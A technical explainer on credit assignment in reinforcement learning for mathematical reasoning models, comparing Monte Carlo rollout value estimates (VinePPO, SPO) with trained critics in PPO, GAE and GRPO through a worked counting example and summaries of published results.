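# Estimating the Value of Steps in Mathematical Reasoning: Monte Carlo Rollouts and Trained Critics

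## What the value of a step is and how it can be estimated

A large language model solves a mathematics problem by writing out a solution in small steps, but a computer can usually check only whether the final answer matches a known correct one. Developers use that check to train the model through reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. A solution receives a reward of 1 if its final answer passes the check and 0 otherwise. The whole solution, which may run to dozens of lines, therefore gets a single reward, even though some lines may have been crucial to it while others changed nothing or nearly ruined it. Reinforcement learning researchers call the task of telling these lines apart the credit assignment problem.

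A natural approach is to estimate the model's chance of success from each point in the solution. A training team can restart the model from that point many times and count the successes, or train a second network, called a critic, to predict the success rate. It can also skip step-level estimates and give every line the same credit.

### A worked solution

Suppose a model must count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The correct answer is 47. The model writes the five steps below. Each step has a fictitious success rate, which is the share of attempts that would end in the correct answer if the same model started again from that point.

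| | Text | Success rate afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | | 0.50 | |
| Step 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Step 2 | Multiples of 15 appear in both lists, so subtract them once. | 0.90 | +0.35 |
| Step 3 | 100 ÷ 15 is about 6.7, so there are 7 of them. | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Step 4 | Check: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90. That makes 6, not 7. | 0.95 | +0.65 |
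| Step 5 | 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The model in training is the *policy*, a rule that gives probabilities for what to write next. The problem together with the text so far is a *prefix*, which plays the part of the "state" in reinforcement learning. A *step* is any stretch of text that receives one score, and where to cut is a matter of convention (a new line or the end of a sentence will do). A *rollout* is a continuation that a model writes from a prefix to the end of a solution. The *value* of a prefix $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the average reward over all the rollouts the policy might produce from it:

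$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R \mid s] = \Pr(\text{verified answer} \mid s, \pi)$$

The second equality holds because the reward $R$ is always 0 or 1. The value after step 2 is thus 0.90. "The value of a step" is loose shorthand for the value of the prefix that ends with that step.

The *advantage* of a step measures how much better it was than what the policy would do on average at that point. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, give the general definition $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. They were working with simulated walking robots, where an action leads to a next state that depends partly on the physics of the simulation. Text has no such physics. Adding a step to a prefix always produces the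 same longer prefix, a property that Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write into their formal model of reasoning as a deterministic transition. The expected reward after the step is then simply the value of the new prefix $s'$, and the advantage becomes a subtraction:

$$A(s,a) = V(s') - V(s)$$

The last column of the table lists these differences. No text follows step 5, so the reward replaces the next value, and the advantage is 1 − 0.95. The five advantages add up to 0.50, the final reward minus the value of the bare problem. The same arithmetic works for tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. The changes over all the tokens in a step add up to the change over the step, and *TPPO* (2026) uses such sums to track how value changes between chosen points in a response.

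Step 3 is false, yet its prefix keeps a value of 0.30 because this model sometimes goes back and catches the error. A model that always rechecked its divisions might succeed 95% of the time from the same prefix, so the error would barely reduce its chance of success. Value therefore depends on both the text and the model that continues it, while correctness depends only on the step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) insist on distinguishing the two in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*.

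### Counting rollouts and training a critic

The direct estimate needs little machinery. From a prefix $s$, the policy writes $K$ independent rollouts, a program checks each final answer, and the estimate is the mean reward:

$$\hat V_{K}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo estimate, and *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) uses it in place of the critic during training. If three of eight rollouts from the end of step 3 recover and reach 47, the estimate is 3/8, or 0.375. The rollouts are used only to calculate this estimate, and the model need not learn from their text.

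A critic is a network with parameters $\phi$ that reads a prefix and outputs a number $V_\phi(s)$. It is commonly a copy of a language model in which a small numerical output has replaced the part that predicts words. For a solution with $T$ prefixes $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and final reward $R$, the simplest training loss is the squared error against the outcome of that one solution:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_\phi(s_t) - R\big)^2$$

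In the worked solution $R = 1$, so the critic receives the target 1 at every prefix, including the one ending in step 3, whose true value is 0.30. A critic trained on this solution alone would learn the wrong value for that prefix. With many solutions, squared error pulls the prediction towards the average of its targets. If thirty of a hundred solutions that pass through this prefix succeed, the average loss for a prediction $v$ is $0.3(v-1)^2 + 0.7v^2$, which is smallest at $v = 0.3$.

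In practice the hundred solutions do not exist, because long texts almost never repeat word for word and the number of possible prefixes grows exponentially with length, a point that Pan and colleagues make about reward models in general. The critic has to generalize from similar prefixes, such as other solutions in which the model rounded a division the wrong way, and its accuracy depends on whether it has learned which similarities matter.

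Both methods estimate the same quantity, the success probability of one model under one way of sampling from it. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* that the single outcome in the critic's loss is itself a Monte Carlo estimate from one rollout, and that the true value can vary along the solution even though the target is the same at every position. *TPPO* likewise treats the average over several continuations as an estimate of what the critic is trained to predict. When training changes the model, the values change too. Fresh rollouts reflect this automatically, whereas a critic needs further training to keep its predictions up to date.

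### Bias and variance

The expected squared error of an estimate $\hat V(s)$ is its squared bias plus its variance. The *bias*, $\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s)] - V(s)$, is the average estimate over many repetitions of the whole estimation procedure, minus the true value. The *variance* measures how widely the estimates from those repetitions spread around their average.

A Monte Carlo estimate has no bias for any $K$, even $K = 1$, so long as the rollouts come from the model whose value is wanted. Its variance is

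$$\frac{V(s)\,(1 - V(s))}{K}$$

With eight rollouts after step 3, the variance of the estimate is 0.21/8, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.16, so either one or four successes would be unsurprising. The variance is zero when the value is 0 or 1 and largest when it is 0.5.

Unlike a Monte Carlo estimate, a trained critic returns the same number every time it is given the same prefix. If it outputs 0.65 after step 3 and the true value is 0.30, repeating the query does not reduce the error. The training data and the random choices made in training do add some variance, so another run might have produced 0.55, but within one run the error is fixed and has much the same effect as bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance in training because a biased signal can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited samples, whereas more samples reduce the effect of variance.

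### From values to weights: PPO, GAE and GRPO

A policy update raises the probability of text with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of text with a negative one, in proportion to its size. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, at first for simulated robots and Atari games, to keep such updates from going too far. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

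$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, the clip function holds $\rho_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant such as 0.2. Take a token in step 4 that had a probability of 0.50. Its advantage is positive, and the objective stops growing once the probability passes 0.60. For a token in step 3 with the same starting probability and a negative advantage, nothing more is to be gained below 0.40.

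The clipping rule leaves open where $\hat A_t$ comes from. PPO normally takes it from a critic by way of Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper on walking robots. GAE starts from the critic's change in prediction at each position, $\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$, where the reward $r_t$ is zero everywhere except at the end, and then adds up the present and later changes with shrinking weights:

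$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

(The general formula also contains a discount factor $\gamma$ for delayed rewards, which work on language models commonly sets to 1.) With $\lambda = 0$ only the first term survives, and the weight on a step is the critic's value after it minus the critic's value before it. With $\lambda = 1$ all the intermediate predictions cancel and what remains is

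$$\hat A_t = R - V_\phi(s_t)$$

i.e., the final reward minus the critic's prediction before the step. Settings in between mix the two. Because the sum normally runs over tokens, even a $\lambda$ close to 1 fades quickly: at 0.95, the change in the critic's prediction a hundred tokens later, which for the last token contains the reward, counts for about 0.006 of its size.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same problem, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and every token of answer $i$ receives

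$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the worked solution belongs to a group of eight answers, four of them correct. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so all five steps receive +1. If it were the only correct answer of the eight, they would all receive about +2.6. If all eight answers are correct, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) explains that this division can change how much each problem counts, depending on how mixed the rewards in its group are.

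The table below applies these formulas to the worked solution using two hypothetical critics. The exact critic outputs the true values. The flat critic outputs 0.60 for the problem and 0.60, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.70 after the first four steps.

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE, λ = 0, exact critic | +0.05 | +0.35 | −0.60 | +0.65 | +0.05 |
| GAE, λ = 1, exact critic | +0.50 | +0.45 | +0.10 | +0.70 | +0.05 |
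| GAE, λ = 0, flat critic | 0.00 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.30 |
| GAE, λ = 1, flat critic | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| GRPO, 4 of 8 correct | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |

With an exact critic and $\lambda = 1$, the slip in step 3 gets a small positive weight because this solution happened to recover. Over many continuations, 30% succeed and give the step a weight of +0.10, while 70% fail and give it −0.90. The average is −0.60, which is the true advantage, so the weight from a single continuation is a noisy but unbiased estimate of it.

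With the flat critic and $\lambda = 0$, the slip gets a weight of zero no matter how many solutions contain it, so the estimate is biased. Setting $\lambda = 1$ corrects the average update, even though the average weight on step 3 is then 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35 instead of the true −0.60. The difference of 0.25 is the critic's error at the prefix before the step, and the same error is added to the weight of every alternative the model might have written there. Since the probabilities of the alternatives must sum to 1, pushing them all up equally changes nothing, and the error drops out of the average update. Schulman and colleagues find that $\lambda = 1$ introduces no bias however poor the critic is, but has high variance, while $\lambda = 0$ is unbiased only if the critic is right.

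GRPO fits the same scheme, with the group mean as a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of the bare problem. Without the division, GRPO is close to GAE at $\lambda = 1$ with a critic whose estimate stays the same throughout the answer. The match is not exact because each answer's own reward counts towards its group mean. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with many more samples per problem than PPO because its whole signal comes from comparing each answer with the others. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent reasoning systems often train this way, largely because removing the critic saves memory and simplifies training at scale.

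### Weighting, labelling and searching

So far the estimates have been used to weight steps in training. This requires estimating advantages under the current policy, and doing so again after every update. Because an advantage is the difference between two neighbouring values, an estimator can be roughly right about how likely a whole solution is to succeed and still give useless weights to its steps.

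Step values also supply labels for process reward models, networks that score the individual steps of a solution. Early versions learned from labels that people assigned to each step by hand. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced these with labels computed from rollouts, and others have followed. A soft label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed, e.g., 0.375 for three successes in eight. A hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does. From the end of step 3, with a true value of 0.30, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds about 94% of the time, so the hard label almost always marks the false step as good. The hard label estimates $1 - (1 - V)^K$, which rises with the number of rollouts $K$, whereas the soft label estimates the step's value $V$ itself.

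"Process reward" is therefore ambiguous. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) sorts earlier work by whether a step's score represents its correctness, the expected outcome after it, or its advantage. Step 3 would score 0, 0.30 and −0.60 respectively.

The remaining use is search. While solving a new problem, a system can draft several candidates for the next step, score them, and continue from the best. After step 2, one candidate might be the slip, with a value of 0.30, and another the sentence "15 × 6 = 90, so there are 6", with a value of 0.96. Only the order of the scores matters, so if the estimator is 0.2 too high on both candidates, the system still picks the right one. Because a new problem has no known answer to check rollouts against, the system can't count successes, and the scores must come from a network trained on problems with known answers.

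*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) uses a network of this kind, trained on Monte Carlo rollouts, and interprets its scores as estimates of the base model's expected future reward, i.e., as values. It ranks complete solutions by the score at the last step instead of the product or the minimum over steps, which other researchers prefer. This rule is sensible if the scores are true values. The worked solution ends at 1.00, but its minimum is 0.30 and the product of its five values is 0.14, so either alternative would penalize a correct answer for a slip that the model had already repaired. If the scores stand for correctness, a reader would want to know about a low minimum.

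### Rollouts per target, and whether to train a network

A process reward model that learns from success fractions is therefore a learned value estimator. *FunPRM* (2026), which concerns computer code, describes the standard method as training a network with a squared-error loss to predict the fraction of $K$ completions that succeed. When $K = 1$, this is the critic's loss from above. Zhang and colleagues similarly observe that rollout labels in effect bring the principles of value models into process reward models. In practice, however, a critic learns alongside a policy that keeps changing, while a process reward model usually learns once, from the rollouts of a fixed model.

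The contrast between "Monte Carlo" and "critic" thus combines two separate decisions about how many rollouts to use for each target and whether to train a network on the targets. Direct estimation uses several rollouts and no network. A process reward model with soft labels uses several rollouts and a network, and a PPO critic uses one rollout and a network. GRPO trains no such network and estimates only the value of the problem itself. Some PPO critics don't quite fit this scheme. Qi and colleagues explain that many implementations compute the critic's target from GAE with $\lambda$ below 1, so the target includes the critic's own earlier predictions, which is called bootstrapping. At $\lambda = 1$, the target is again the plain outcome.

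Rollouts are unbiased, but *Learning Planning-based Reasoning by Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing* (2024) gives two reasons to train a network: simulating from every step is slow and takes a lot of compute, and the results are noisy. A trained network estimates a step's value in one pass, and because it is fitted to many noisy targets, it averages over similar prefixes. This averaging helps only when the prefixes' true values are also similar. If the network treats the prefix with 7 multiples of 15 much like the one with 6, it will blur the difference between their values.

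With a fixed number of rollouts, using more per target means covering fewer prefixes. For example, 8,000 rollouts can be split into eight for each of 1,000 prefixes or one for each of 8,000. Both sets of targets are correct on average, and a flexible enough network with enough data would learn the same values from either, but the targets averaged over eight rollouts are less noisy. PPO needs even fewer rollouts per target, because a single finished solution supplies a target for every prefix along it. However, those targets are all the same number, and when a lucky recovery like the one in step 4 makes that number 1, it is too high for every earlier prefix.

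## The case for sampling rollouts from each step

Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that a training team can measure the value of a step, so it doesn't need to train a network to predict it. The state of a half-written solution is just its text, so the model can restart from it as often as the team likes. A critic's task is harder because it must identify promising partial solutions, which is much of what the policy is still learning to do, and also predict how this particular policy will continue. Rollouts don't require this prediction, because the policy writes the continuations itself.

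GRPO works very well even though it gives every token of an answer the same credit. This may be because credit for individual steps matters little. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect instead that critics judge steps so badly that dropping them loses almost nothing, in which case accurate step-level credit could still improve training. Their method, VinePPO, tests this by changing only how PPO estimates advantages.

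### From robot simulators to text

The name "vine" comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), in which Schulman, Levine and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players with a forerunner of PPO. Their ordinary "single path" procedure ran the policy from start to finish and scored each action by the rewards that followed it. In the "vine" variant, they picked some of the states along a run, reset the simulator to each one, tried several actions there and followed each action with a short rollout. They called it "vine" because the rollouts branched off the run like offshoots from a stem.

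The vine variant gave much better advantage estimates for the same number of scored actions. But it needed far more calls to the simulator, and it only worked where the simulator could return to an arbitrary state, which rules out a physical robot. Better estimates also did not always lead to better play. In single runs on seven Atari games, the vine variant beat the single-path variant on two, lost on four and tied on one.

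Returning to an earlier state is easy in text because the model only has to process the prefix again. Rollouts still require extra sampling, but software for generating text is now fast enough to make this practical, at least for short solutions.

### How VinePPO scores a solution

As in PPO, the current policy first generates several solutions to each problem. A program then cuts each solution into steps. It cuts at line breaks for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and also at punctuation marks for MATH, a harder set from high-school competitions. For MATH, it leaves formulas whole unless a step is longer than 100 characters, in which case it looks for a place to cut, such as an equals sign.

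Next, the current policy samples $K$ auxiliary rollouts from the problem alone and $K$ more from the end of each step except the last. The main experiments use $K = 9$. For the five-step solution about multiples of 3 and 5, that gives 45 rollouts, which might turn out as follows.

| Prefix ends with | Correct rollouts out of 9 | Estimated value | Estimated advantage of the step | True advantage |
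|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 5 | 0.56 | | |
| Step 1 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Step 2 | 8 | 0.89 | +0.33 | +0.35 |
| Step 3 | 3 | 0.33 | −0.56 | −0.60 |
| Step 4 | 9 | 1.00 | +0.67 | +0.65 |
| Step 5 | none needed | 1.00 (the reward) | 0.00 | +0.05 |

Each step's estimated advantage is the difference between the values in two neighbouring rows, and every token in the step receives it. The tokens in the false line "so there are 7 of them" all get −0.56, even though the solution earned a reward of 1. VinePPO leaves steps with an advantage of zero out of the loss, so this solution would not change how the model writes steps 1 and 5. VinePPO keeps PPO's clipping rule and its penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

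The 2015 method tried alternative actions at each branching point, whereas VinePPO compares the model's chance of reaching a correct answer before and after the one step it wrote.

### Why the average update is right for any K

Write $u_k$ for the $k$-th step of a solution, $s_k$ for the prefix before it and $\theta$ for the policy's parameters. The plain policy gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, is

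$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_k \mid s_k)\; A(s_k, u_k)\Big]$$

The log-probability of a step is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so multiplying it by the step's advantage is the same as giving that advantage to each token. Longer steps require fewer rollouts and introduce no bias, but tokens that contributed nothing also get credit or blame.

VinePPO replaces the true advantage with the difference between two Monte Carlo estimates. Each of them is unbiased, so

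$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_K(s_{k+1}) - \hat V_K(s_k) \,\big|\, s_k, u_k\big] = V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k) = A(s_k, u_k)$$

The advantage enters the gradient only as a multiplier, so errors that average to zero in the advantage also average to zero in the gradient. This holds for any $K$. With a single rollout at each point, the estimate for step 3 can only be −1, 0 or +1. It is −1 with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and +1 with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Its average is therefore −0.60, which equals the true advantage.

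The PPO runs in these experiments used $\lambda = 1$, the best setting Kazemnejad and colleagues found in their search. At that setting a critic's errors cancel out of PPO's average update too, so lack of bias cannot by itself explain why VinePPO would beat PPO. The two methods differ in how noisy each update is. PPO's weight on step 3 depends on whether one continuation recovers, so even with an exact critic its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. VinePPO's weight has a variance of $(0.21 + 0.09)/K$, because both of its estimates are noisy. This is 0.30 for $K = 1$, higher than PPO's variance with an exact critic, but 0.033 for $K = 9$, about a sixth of PPO's. A real critic's errors usually add further noise to PPO's updates.

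The guarantee applies only to the plain gradient. Both methods depart from it by using PPO's clipping, making a second pass over each batch and rescaling advantages across the batch. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds that the estimate is unbiased only for the sampling procedure that produced the rollouts. Rollouts at a different temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choices are) would measure a different success rate. Feeding the text back into the model can also give slightly different results from resuming the original computation.

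### Training results on MATH and GSM8K

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, DeepSeekMath (7 billion parameters) and RhoMath (1.1 billion). They fine-tuned each model on the example solutions in each dataset, and every method started from the resulting models. Each iteration of PPO or VinePPO used 64 problems with eight solutions each. Over about eight passes through the data, the policy learned from about 64 solutions per problem, and the other methods had the same amount of training data. These figures exclude VinePPO's auxiliary rollouts. The team tuned the settings for PPO and reused them unchanged for VinePPO, which if anything favoured PPO.

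The baselines included PPO, GRPO and RLOO, which is closely related to GRPO and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same problem. Two more baselines, RestEM and DPO+, did not use reinforcement learning in the usual sense. RestEM repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, and DPO+ trains it on pairs of correct and incorrect ones.

VinePPO outperformed PPO and the other baselines on both datasets. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, PPO answered 42.8% of the test problems correctly, averaged over 16 rounds of testing, and VinePPO scored higher. The gap was wider on MATH than on the easier GSM8K. On MATH, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer gradient steps with DeepSeekMath 7B and nine times fewer with RhoMath 1.1B. Comparing gradient steps favors VinePPO, since each of its steps involves much more sampling, but it was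 also faster in running time. Accuracy rose as $K$ increased from 1 to 3 to 9.

Models can raise their training accuracy by memorizing solutions, so Kazemnejad and colleagues compared models at equal training accuracy. Those trained with VinePPO had higher test accuracy. A plausible reason is that a method with uniform credit reinforces every line of a correct solution, including incidental ones, whereas VinePPO mostly reinforces the lines that changed the outcome. Consistent with this explanation, VinePPO also reached a given accuracy with less change from the starting model's output probabilities.

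In another test, the team raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 1.0 during the first third of training. The higher temperatures produced more varied solutions, which helped VinePPO learn faster. PPO did not benefit, and its training broke down at 1.0, probably because its critic had to evaluate more unfamiliar text, whereas rollouts can estimate the value of a prefix without earlier training on similar text.

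Some of the computed advantages match how a teacher would mark the steps. In one solution, the model had to find the vertex of the parabola $y = -3x^2 - 30x - 81$. The two lines in which it completed the square received +0.2 and +0.5, and the remaining lines received zero. In another, the model had to find $g(4)$ from a formula for $g(f(x))$. The line in which it set out to compute $f(4)$, instead of the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, received −0.6.

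In a third, less reassuring example, the model wrote two routine and correct lines while adding 2 to a fraction, and they received advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues say that these lines affected the chance of success without being meaningfully wrong or insightful. Sampling noise could also produce these values. The value estimated between the two lines is added when calculating the first advantage and subtracted when calculating the second, so an unlucky batch of rollouts there makes the first line look harmful and the second look helpful. If the values were near 0.5 and $K$ was 9, the difference between two estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.24.

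### Choosing better places to restart

Line breaks and full stops are convenient boundaries, but the value may not change much between them. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, instead place boundaries according to the model's uncertainty. They agree that critics are a poor fit for language models, and add that this is partly because each problem is like a separate environment and a critic is trained on only a few solutions to each, perhaps eight.

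Their method first finds the *cutpoints*, the tokens to which the policy gave a probability below a threshold $\rho$, set at 0.9:

$$\mathcal{U} = \{\, t : \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) < \rho \,\}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $s_t$ is the text before it. A cutpoint is a position where the model might easily have written something else. If every token in a passage is nearly certain, almost all rollouts from its start would reproduce it, so the values at its two ends must be nearly equal and a second batch of rollouts from its end would add almost no information. The method therefore divides the cutpoints evenly among segments, with five per segment in the main experiment.

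In one of the paper's examples, a woman sells 24 maple trees at $300 each and 600 pines at $200 each. The model multiplied 600 by $300 for the maples, and the digit 6 was a cutpoint. In the next line, it multiplied 24 by $200 for the pines. That line is just as wrong but contains no cutpoint, because after swapping the numbers once, the model was almost sure to do so again. A boundary at the end of that line would therefore have revealed little.

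Once it has the boundaries, SPO-chain, the version for short solutions, estimates advantages as VinePPO does. It samples nine independent rollouts at each boundary and takes the difference between the averages at neighbouring boundaries. It then assigns each segment's advantage to the cutpoint tokens inside it and ignores the other tokens, a technique Guo and colleagues call a probability mask.

With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, SPO-chain answered 56.7% of the test problems correctly, against 45.7% for GRPO. It also beat VinePPO with fewer boundaries. Most of the baseline figures, including VinePPO's, come from the earlier paper, but the comparison is fairly well matched because Guo and colleagues built on the same code and kept most of the settings. Their own run of GRPO came within about a point of the 44.6% reported in that paper. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, SPO-chain only matched VinePPO,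 again with fewer boundaries.

The team then varied parts of the method on GSM8K. Cutpoint boundaries worked better than line breaks or segments of equal length. Placing a boundary after every two cutpoints worked slightly better than placing one after every five, and much better than one after every hundred. This suggests that having some step-level credit matters a great deal, but very fine divisions add little.

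The mask complicates that conclusion:

| Accuracy on GSM8K, RhoMath 1.1B | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Estimating the values of segments adds 9.3 percentage points without the mask, but only 3.1 with it. GRPO makes up most of the difference by concentrating its uniform credit on uncertain tokens, without any rollouts from the middle of a solution. Part of the apparent benefit of knowing which steps helped may therefore come from not updating on predictable tokens. The same may be true of VinePPO's results, because it drops steps whose advantage is zero, and many of those will be predictable.

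### Larger models and longer solutions

A fair objection is that the VinePPO experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and capped solutions at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models now write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem, which means more places to restart from and longer rollouts. Guo and colleagues considered VinePPO impractical for such solutions and did not run it on them. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) accept that Monte Carlo estimates are unbiased but judge that they require too much computation for fine-grained credit during training on long solutions. They instead estimate values from the probability that the model assigns to a known reference solution. This needs no rollouts, but the estimates tend to be too low.

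For longer solutions, Guo and colleagues arrange the rollouts in a tree, so that the policy can also train on them. They tested this version, SPO-tree, on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, limiting training solutions to 2,000 tokens at first and 4,000 later. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems under different length limits at test time.

| Token limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
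|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO is large when the token limit is low and almost disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish. Better credit assignment seems to have helped the model shorten its solutions more than it helped it solve new problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder competition, SPO-tree and GRPO tied at limits of both 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

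Other teams also restart from intermediate points, but from fewer of them. *TRACE* (2026) describes a method that predicts which prefixes will be most informative and branches only from those. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it averaged 71.1% in mathematics, compared with 70.0% for GRPO. On the 14-billion-parameter model, it averaged 74.9%, compared with 73.5%. These gains are small, but they come from larger models and from a comparison in which both methods used the same total number of rollouts. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) branches at only one point, the end of the model's reasoning. Sampling several final answers there instead of one gave a steadier estimate of the reasoning's quality, and accuracy improved in several domains.

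The strongest results at scale come from *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026). The team, at Nvidia, used two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models. Before changing the training, they measured how misleading a single outcome can be. They removed the last 10% of the reasoning from correct solutions and had the model finish again. For short solutions to hard problems, only 74% of the new endings were correct, so many of the original answers had been partly lucky.

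The training method cuts every solution at the 90% mark, samples eight continuations and replaces the solution's original reward with their average reward. GRPO then proceeds as usual, except that when a solution with a wrong answer gets a positive advantage, a correct continuation replaces it in the training data. The method roughly doubles the computation spent on rollouts. On AIME 2026, it raised Nemotron-3-Nano's score from 89.6% to 95.4%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 91.5%.

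Extra samples alone did not produce this gain. The team also ran GRPO with 128 complete answers per problem, matching the new method's number of continuations, but it reached only 91.9% and used much more compute. The position of the cut also mattered. Cutting at 50% or 75% worked nearly as well as at 90%, but cutting within the first quarter made the model worse than before training, because the value of such a short prefix mostly reflects how hard the problem is. At 99%, the text often already contained the answer, and the benefit disappeared.

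AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a lead of 3.9 points amounts to little more than one problem. Qian and colleagues also chose the best version of each model by its scores on the same exams they report. The second model, from the Qwen family, beat GRPO by one point on AIME 2026. Still, the experiment shows that averaging over rollouts from a prefix can help large models whose solutions run to more than 20,000 tokens. However, the method assigns a single value to each solution, so a mistake halfway through gets the same credit as the line that corrects it.

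## The case for training a critic

VinePPO doesn't use rollouts from one problem to estimate values in another. Nine continuations from the end of step 3 show that the model recovers from its slip about a third of the time, but when it makes a similar slip in another problem, VinePPO has to sample nine more. A critic trained on many such slips can lower its prediction as soon as a new one appears. It also predicts a value for every token in a single pass over the finished solution, so the solution doesn't have to be divided into steps. Its prediction for the problem alone can replace GRPO's group average, so the policy can train on one answer per problem, which leaves room for more problems in the same batch.

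In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) make the boldest version of this argument. They accept that methods without a critic work well, but they expect a good critic to improve the best results that training can achieve. One subtle error often ruins the whole solution to a hard problem, and a critic can identify that error with less noise than Monte Carlo estimates. These benefits depend on an accurate critic, and critics had performed poorly on long solutions. Defenders of critics blame the training recipes, which teams had largely copied from work on simulated robots and chat models.

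### A critic that favoured early tokens

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced one failure to how teams initialized their critics. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems with the usual PPO settings. Its solutions soon became much shorter, and its accuracy fell. The answer checker ignored length, so the pressure toward shorter solutions had to come from the advantages. When the team plotted advantages against token position, they found that earlier tokens had higher advantages.

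Teams that train chat models often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network that scores complete responses. A reward model is trained only on the score at the last token. It gives half a solution a low score because the text is incomplete, and the score rises as the solution gets longer, whatever the text contains. True values don't drift this way, because the value of a prefix is the average of the values that can follow it. GAE treats each rise as credit. If the prediction rises by 0.001 with every token and $\lambda$ is 0.95, GAE's weights add up to 20 and most tokens receive an undeserved bonus of 0.02. Tokens near the end receive less because fewer rises follow them.

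The remedy is *value pretraining*. Before the policy starts to learn, Yuan and colleagues sample solutions from it and train the critic on their outcomes. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, while its predictions moved into the right range, and then more slowly. They think the critic was learning which tokens mattered during the slow phase. Pretraining for 100 steps worked better than for 50, and better than for 150, perhaps because the critic had begun to overfit by then. They did not show exactly how higher advantages for early tokens shorten a solution, but the collapse in length no longer occurred once they pretrained the critic.

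### How the final reward fades

Because GAE's weights shrink with distance, the reward is scaled by $\lambda^n$ at a token $n$ positions before the end. Over 1,000 tokens, this factor is about 0.00004 for $\lambda = 0.99$ and $5 \times 10^{-23}$ for $\lambda = 0.95$.

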